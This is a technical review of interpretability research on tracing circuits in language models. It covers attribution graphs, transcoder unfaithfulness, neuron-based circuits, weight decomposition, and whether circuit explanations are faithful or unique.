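An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can miss the main step in a computation. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which is correct but explains very little. The model presumably chose "Sally" because that name had followed "Aunt" earlier, but no edge in the graph represents this. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which the same gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

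Kamath and colleagues addressed this in July 2025 by splitting attention scores into products of features. The study of questions asked with harmful intent used the same method. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 products, plus terms for biases and errors, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest. In the Aunt Sally example, an important feature on the key side, at "Sally", represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed it from the keys of the relevant heads, the model guessed common aunts' names instead.

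Explaining an edge also requires knowing which attention heads carried it. If each layer has 20 heads, information can pass through any one of them or bypass them all, so five layers allow 21⁵ routes, or about four million. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders to place features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. However, this makes edges through MLP layers nonlinear, and keeping them linear was the main reason for using transcoders. These edges may be accurate only very close to the prompt being studied.

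Asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku outputs "Yes". It outputs "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". The researchers expected the model to determine that bananas are yellow and then compare the colours, but they found no clear evidence of that. Instead, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. The product of the "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score in the first set of heads and lowers it in the second, while the product of "red" and "banana" does the opposite. An ordinary attribution graph would show "banana" features leading to a judgement of plausible or implausible, but not what determined which judgement the model reached.

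In a test of this, suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the queries of those heads, shifted attention from one set to the other and changed the answer to "No". The same heads also seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

The method explains attention scores, but positions compete for attention, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the other words scored low. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues could show that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes still hid most of how the model had computed that feature.

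Another approach is to replace the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces each attention layer with many more heads that are simple. Each head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active on each token. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that starting Lorsa's training from the directions the original heads use sharply reduced the number of dead parameters. Kamath and colleagues tried a similar replacement but set it aside for now because its errors built up from layer to layer.

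*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, by training GPT-2 further until most of its attention disappears. Over ten attribution graphs, explaining 90 per cent of attention's contribution took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original GPT-2. These graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

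### How a transcoder can skip a step

A false path is worse than a gap because nothing in the graph marks it as false. A transcoder is trained to reproduce each layer's output with few active features, whether or not it follows the model's own steps. Suppose that in the model, A activates B in one layer, and B activates C in a later one. Because a cross-layer transcoder feature can write to many layers, a feature for A can produce both B and C directly. The transcoder reproduces the outputs accurately, but the graph shows A → B and A → C, with no edge from B to C.

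This shortcut adds little to the usual sparsity penalty. An active feature adds tanh(*s* × *L*), where *s* is its activation times a constant and *L* is the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If *s* is 1 and each decoder vector has length 1, a feature that writes to one layer adds tanh(1) = 0.76. Writing to a second layer as well raises *L* to √2 and the penalty to only 0.89, whereas using a separate feature for the second step would bring the total to 1.52.

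*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the effect in a small network with a known circuit. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the network computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). Each input is 1 or −1, and the answer is true if *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons, where ReLU turns negative values into zero:

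*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)

*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)

*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

For the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), *e* and *g* are 1, *f* and *h* are 0, and *i* is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A transcoder that followed these steps would need three active features, for *e*, *g* and *i*. But one first-layer feature can do the same job:

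ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3)

This equals 1 for (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 possible inputs. It can write the values of *e* and *g* to the first layer's output and the value of *i* to the second layer's. Four such features cover every case where the answer is true.

The trained CLT learned essentially this solution. It copied both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features, while a per-layer transcoder learned to compute *i* from *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. Setting *e* to 0 after the first layer has run makes *i* fall from 1 to 0 in the real network, but according to the CLT's circuit, *i* should stay at 1.

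A network with 16 possible inputs is unusually easy to turn into a lookup table. A full table for 40 yes-or-no inputs could need about a trillion entries, so a CLT can't replace all of a language model's computation with a lookup table, but it could still do so for common patterns.

The evidence from real models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of Gemma-2 2B, almost all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers. Even a faithful CLT should show some of this imbalance, because it is designed to merge features that the model repeats across layers.

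The two graphs also differed on the MIT software licence, a standard text that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model continues with "sell". The per-layer graph combined features for forms of "sell" with features for lists of present-tense verbs, so general grammar seemed to contribute to the memorised answer. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features and traced the answer mostly to individual words, as if the model had looked up the whole phrase.

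The verb features were active on 11 of 20 other lists of verbs and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them in Gemma made it write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. These results favour the per-layer account, though without a known circuit the researchers could not rule out that the CLT was right. They suggest penalising each decoder vector separately or limiting how many layers a feature can write to, but had not tested either. Another option is to trace circuits through the model's own neurons, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

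Per-layer transcoders are not immune. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to copy a single layer that turns every number in a list into its absolute value. The natural solution has two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The transcoder learned this easily. Olah then made one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature for that whole input, because one active feature adds less to the sparsity penalty than three. The original layer has no such feature and processes the repeated input the same way as any other.

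The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the real layer raises only the first output. A memorised feature such as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) also rises from 1 to 1.1, but raises all three outputs. Olah therefore added a penalty for responding to small changes differently from the original layer. This largely removed the memorised feature but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and doubts that a transcoder should match a real model's responses perfectly, because superposition adds interference that isn't worth copying.

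### Tests that cannot fail

Not all interventions in the original model can expose a graph's false paths. A CLT feature writes to several layers, and its effect on one layer may already cause part of its effect on the next. Adding the full change at every layer could therefore count the same effect twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance, and hold the outputs at those values. The model computes freely only after the last layer in the range, so the intervention can't expose false paths within it.

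Suppose a graph shows a chain from feature A in layer 1 to B in layer 3, C in layer 5 and D in layer 8, and researchers patch layers 1 to 5. As in the acronym experiments, suppressing A automatically lowers B, because the patch uses the same weights as the edge from A to B. B would fall even if the original model never used it.

The fall in B also has no effect on C, because the patch holds the outputs of layers 3 and 4 at values calculated without that fall. The experiment therefore doesn't test the step from B to C. If C changes, it is because A also writes to C directly.

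D and the final output are more informative because the model computes them after the patch ends. D might not change as predicted if a mechanism missing from the graph outweighs the one shown, or if the chain doesn't exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the output the most important validation. A swap that changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" is especially good evidence, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that city.

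The correlation of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found between graph influence and the effects of removing features was partly automatic, because they patched each feature over its own layer and the next two. In their case studies, they also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This can show that a feature is able to affect the output, but it makes the graph look more reliable than it would in a test with the range fixed beforehand.

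In a harder test, researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared all the resulting activations. One layer later, the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). But the normalised error was already about 0.4, and the mismatch grew considerably over later layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than single steps, unless an experiment has tested the whole chain.

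### Lookup tables in place of curves

A graph can also predict the right effects but miss a simpler description of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues say in the joint review that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. They cite evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The helix combines a line that tracks a number's size with circles that track its remainders after division.

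A model could represent last digits as angles on a circle, with 36 degrees per unit so that ten units make a full turn. The digit 6 is then at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees represents 5, the last digit of 15. Adding angles works for any two digits. Attribution graphs instead show separate features, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9 and another for numbers ending in 7 and 8.

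The lookup features may correspond to a real intermediate step in the model rather than being artefacts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a single step through a neuron or a transcoder feature can't detect a sum in general. Suppose a feature's input is a weighted sum of features for the two numbers, and it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The total input over those two problems equals the total over 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same numbers in the same positions. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore activate the feature too, although neither makes 5. The model needs some intermediate step to avoid this error.

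Olah separates explanations that are false from those that are true but needlessly complicated. A curve that a transcoder approximates with many separate features could belong to the second kind. The graph would still be useful for tracing 36 + 59, but a reader could study it for a long time without noticing the curve. Addition isn't the only example. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which appeared in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2025, found geometric structure behind how a language model performs a counting task. (A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface.)

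### From one prompt to a general algorithm

A graph of 57 + 39 traces only that sum, and different features may be active for 12 + 30. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret the fixed weights between features for addition, and these weights come closer to a general account. They connect features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For instance, features for sums ending in 5 received input from both the "6 plus 9" and the "7 plus 8" features.

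Outside such narrow sets of prompts, interference weights are a problem. These are connections between features that do nothing useful or even make the model worse. They arise because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the number of features that share it. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Writing the first at strength 1 also changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5, even if the features are unrelated.

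A single-prompt graph avoids most of this, because it includes only features that are active on that prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. One way to clean up the fixed weights is to favour features that are often active together, but that hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time.

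Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights. They then estimated how much each weight changed the model's predictions and, for a sample, whether removing it made the predictions better or worse.

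The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. Other paths normally outweigh it, so its effect on predictions is about a thousandth of that of the most influential weights from the same token. Someone who read the model's largest weights as its circuits would still rank this one first.

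Turner and colleagues removed the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect, and the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 0.01 from about 3.3. Removing 99 per cent badly damaged the model. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of the weights were helpful on average. They estimate that keeping 90 per cent of the total benefit would take about 2.4 per cent of the weights, or 8 million, which is still more than the original model has. They conclude that filtering out interference won't be enough to make even this tiny model readable as a whole, and researchers will probably need better units than the current features.

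## Can circuits be traced through neurons instead of learned features?

The features in an attribution graph come from a transcoder, which researchers train to replace the model's MLP layers and which may compute their outputs differently. MLP neurons are already part of the model. Each one adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, and these additions sum exactly to the layer's output. A graph of neurons therefore needs no error nodes, and researchers can draw one for any open model, at any stage of its training, without first training a transcoder.

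A neuron graph also can't merge two steps into one feature, which the cross-layer transcoder did in the small XOR network. Its edges can still be misleading, because the usual tracing methods freeze attention and approximate the other nonlinear operations.

Researchers turned away from neurons because so few seemed to have a clear meaning. Several studies from 2026 attribute much of that impression to older models and weaker tools.

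### Tracing a circuit of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Transluce and Stanford University, gives two reasons why earlier neuron circuits looked so large. One is that many earlier comparisons used the entries of the MLP's compressed output, which have no special role in the computation, instead of the neurons, the longer list of values computed before it. Switching to neurons made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

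The other reason is how the researchers assigned credit. They used RelP, which, like attribution patching, multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but computes the gradient on a simplified model. To simplify the model, RelP freezes the attention patterns, the rescaling denominators and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values from the original run.

RelP also treats products differently. In Llama, as in many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a second value. If these are 3 and 2, the activation is 6. An ordinary gradient credits the gate with 3 × 2 = 6 and the second value with 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the activation of 6.

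The researchers tested this on sentences whose verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". They ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations. On 40 new pairs, keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. This circuit is about as small as the ones they found with features from sparse autoencoders. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for the integrated gradients method they had tried first.

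Choosing between "is" and "are" is a simple task, though, and the attention heads kept working normally throughout the test. The connections were also far harder to reduce than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80 per cent of the logit difference. Nobody could read a graph of that size, and the researchers acknowledge that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

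### The Dallas question in neurons

The researchers next gave the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they used RelP to find 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the sum of the top five logits. They picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

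The match is less striking than it looks, because the researchers knew which groups to look for and left out 234 neurons. Some labels are also imprecise. The description of one "Dallas" neuron mainly mentions Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'".

Steering gave better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

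They also varied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions, which kept it close to its normal range. In most cases this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". So the model had the state available, and this neuron helped it get from the state to the capital.

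### What a single neuron does

A circuit traced through neurons is only as readable as the descriptions of those neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a short description can fit a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights. The paper is from Goodfire, which also replicated circuit tracing in GPT-2.

The researchers classified neurons by what they do in a circuit rather than by the texts that activate them. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the cases with similar circuits. Each group is a "mode" of the neuron. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

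Two uses of a neuron can look unrelated but have a common origin. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its fixed list of numbers to the residual stream or subtract it. Each sign counts as a "pole". From preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. But these shares depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for the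 Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested whether another model could use it to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text. The model was right 95 per cent of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom comes close to a neuron's topic, and a description as vague as "places in the American West" might do well for the Colorado neuron. An accuracy of 95 per cent would also be too low for finding rare activations. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it will flag about 50 passages by mistake for each one that activates the neuron.

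A harder test was to predict a neuron's activation on each token from its description. When the researchers removed the neuron, the model's predictions got worse. Replacing the missing activations with the predicted ones undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone, but only where the neuron's activation was strong.

### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still contribute the same thing to each of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs make it look like a mixture of computer security and the Bible, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

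Shone and Dunlap, whose study Anthropic published, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read each neuron's output with the J-lens, which translates internal directions into concepts using gradients averaged over many token positions. The low figure therefore depends partly on that translation. In its October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic reports that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average.

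They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This matters for circuit tracing because a concept would be hard to follow from layer to layer if each layer represented it differently.

Shone and Dunlap found that facts were spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many of these neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore affect the answer through several interpretable paths.

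### How many neurons one token needs

Much of the case for tracing circuits through neurons is that few of them matter at once. Goodfire's Qwen model is a mixture of experts, in which each MLP layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only some of them. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

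In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent excludes the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

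The post also applies the 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models with up to 35 billion weights. Within each family of ordinary models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A researcher would not need all of these neurons to explain one answer, since many presumably do routine work. Still, the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged only 235 active features per token. That CLT copied the model much less accurately, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why researchers accept some error in exchange for fewer units.

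Learned features can also describe parts of the model that have no neurons. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models compress extra concepts into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into the MLP neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If so, neurons are good units for describing what an MLP computes, but researchers still need another way to separate the concepts that attention heads read from the residual stream.

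For some practical purposes, it also helps to train a method for the specific task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without any training or labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

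Most of Goodfire's evidence concerns strong activations, and an average over ordinary text can hide failures on unusual prompts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Transcoders can fail badly on such text, as they did on the scrambled request for malware. A neuron graph for that request would have no error nodes, but the descriptions of its neurons might not apply to scrambled words.

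### Splitting the model's weights into parts

Neurons and features both describe activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split the weights that produce the activations. Their method, developed at Goodfire, writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple parts called subcomponents:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, *v*, from its input and writes one direction, *u*, to its output. If the input is *x*, the first subcomponent contributes (*v*₁ · *x*) *u*₁. The subcomponents and a remainder, Δ, add up to exactly the original matrix, and training keeps Δ small.

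A second network learns to estimate how much each subcomponent matters at each token, from 0 (it can be removed) to 1 (it must stay). Training rewards low estimates, but also tests them by weakening the subcomponents with low estimates, in many combinations, and measuring whether the model's predictions change. Some combinations are random, and others come from a search for the most damaging ones.

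Removing all the seemingly unimportant subcomponents together isn't a sufficient test of importance, because their effects can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it. The method therefore has to count both as important.

Testing many combinations also discourages the kind of memorisation that makes transcoders unfaithful. Suppose the decomposition replaced one general mechanism with three specialised copies, each able to do the whole job on its own set of texts. The output would be right with only the relevant copy switched on, but the random combinations would partly switch on the other two and make the output too large. When Braun and colleagues allowed the method up to four times as many subcomponents, it used no more of them, whereas larger transcoders split their features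 into narrower ones.

They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. The method used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and needed an average of 205 at each token. For the same number of active units, it raised the loss less than transcoders did. This advantage disappeared when they trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

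The 10,000 subcomponents, which cover both attention and the MLP layers, are fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons. Linsefors cites the low count in the MLP layers as one reason to doubt that neurons are in superposition. But the decomposition may also have missed some of the model's computation. When Braun and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Even a loss of 2.84, less than 5 per cent above the original, corresponded to only 27 per cent of training. Goodfire's 2.9 per cent rise in loss on the Qwen model may therefore be more significant than it sounds, although a much larger model could behave differently.

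The estimates of importance also fail under a thorough search for the most damaging combination. After 20 steps of searching, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 160 steps they differed by 25. Braun and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should withstand every such search, but they haven't settled how much it should withstand.

### Circuits of weights

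This approach adds the most to neuron circuits in its treatment of attention. Braun and colleagues split attention scores into pairs of subcomponents, much as Kamath and colleagues split them into pairs of features. However, a pair of subcomponents can act in several heads at once.

In the second layer of the small model, for example, one head gives most of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would normally call it a "previous token head" and study it alone. Braun and colleagues traced this attention pattern to one query and one key subcomponent, which are active on nearly every token and raise attention to recent positions in several heads. They removed query subcomponents from that layer one at a time, and attention to recent tokens fell greatly only when they removed this one.

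Another pair helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". The query subcomponent responds to the verb, and the key subcomponent responds to "it". When both are present, attention moves from the verb back to "it". The pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so its function is cruder than the grammatical rule it resembles. An ordinary attribution graph would not show how the pair matches these words or when it matches them wrongly.

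Braun and colleagues also built attribution graphs with subcomponents as nodes. As a proof of concept, they used what they had learned to manually edit the weights involved in predicting emoticons, and the model's predictions changed as they intended.

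## How can a real circuit be told from a plausible story?

Researchers usually test whether a proposed circuit is necessary for the behaviour, sufficient to produce it on its own, and minimal, with no unnecessary parts.

These tests can conflict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Three circuits could explain why the output always equals X:

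| Proposed circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No, because B still works | Yes |
| B | Yes | No, because A still works | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No, because either would do |

None of these circuits passes all three tests. If the output needed both copies, the circuit with A alone would instead be necessary but not sufficient. Language models have many redundant parts, including some that take over when others fail, so a circuit that fails a test may still be real.

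*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied strict versions of these tests to six circuits. The two synthetic circuits did well. Of the four that researchers had found in trained models, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed two of the three tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed one. The other two, including the GPT-2 small circuit for choosing between two names, passed none. The paper also proposes an easier test, which compares a proposed circuit with random ones. If the proposed circuit is correct, a random circuit should match its performance only when the random circuit happens to contain the proposed one.

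### What replaces the rest of the model

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers have to replace the activations outside it, and their choice of replacement affects the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

They then retested the two-name circuit, which had originally kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. The score rose when they replaced individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activations at every token position, instead of only at positions where the circuit didn't use them. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did, and others gave scores below zero because the circuit gave the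 wrong name the higher logit.

A circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the logit difference on one prompt is 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, and on another prompt it is 1 in the full model and 2 in the circuit. Adding the differences across prompts and then dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives (3 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 100 per cent. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. The original study added first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

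In a tiny transformer with a known program, whether a connection seems necessary depends on what replaces its activation. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another text therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information and makes the connection seem essential.

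Both results are correct, because replacing activations with those from another text can detect only what differs between the two texts. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover this circuit fully, but they had defined the correct circuit by replacing activations with zeros and run the searches by replacing them with activations from other texts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

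### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A circuit can be necessary for a task only because the model needs it for almost everything it does. It can also be an average of circuits that differ between prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds two tests for these problems. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter on every example of a task, and it is specific if removing it harms performance on that task more than on others.

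The researchers tested five models with 2 to 4 billion weights on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles, school science questions and choosing between two names. To find each task's circuit, they used 1,000 examples and, for each one, kept the top 10 per cent of the model's parts, ranked by EAP-IG or RelP, two of the fast estimates of patching effects. The circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples.

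They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual neurons:

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
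| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's circuit can badly damage performance on that task, but removing another task's circuit does about as much damage on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of which were whole MLP layers that presumably help process almost any text. Addition was a partial exception, because the parts found only in its circuit accounted for 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on other tasks.

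The neuron circuits are specific but not consistent. The model could still be using the same method for each example, since a science question about magnets and one about frogs could go through the same steps with different neurons. Neurons were most consistent on a logic task and a colour-copying task, where the examples probably share more words. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they didn't clearly combine the advantages of both kinds of circuit.

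The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23.

### Many explanations for one small network

Two methods might find different circuits because one of them is wrong, or because several circuits fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call the second case non-identifiability.

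Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. In it, the researchers found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer on every test input without the rest of the network.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if only values above 1.5 count. The circuits averaged about 536 interpretations each that were consistent from layer to layer, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

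Some of this variety comes from giving a yes-or-no label to a neuron that computes a sum. "OR" and "AND" each partly describe the same addition, so a researcher who could say "it adds" would not have to choose between them. But the same problem appeared when Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They tested two candidates by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching their steps to the network's neurons.

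As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. That gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn many tasks, are less ambiguous than these networks. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

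### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether small changes in method lead to different ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC, the automated search that uses real patches, finds substantially different circuits when it tests the heads within each layer in a different order. Edge attribution patching has no random steps, but its circuits for the two-name task changed when the researchers used different names.

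Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, made a much larger comparison. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would describe the same system in the same way. Mahale searched for circuits for the two-name task in GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The settings included how the search removed connections, how it measured the effect and how large a circuit had to be. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit.

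The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale turned each circuit into a short standard statement about which layers it mainly used and how widely it was spread. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour depends on many parts, mainly in early layers. The next, from 28 per cent, was that it depends on a few parts, mainly in late layers. Two randomly chosen circuits produced different statements 73 per cent of the time.

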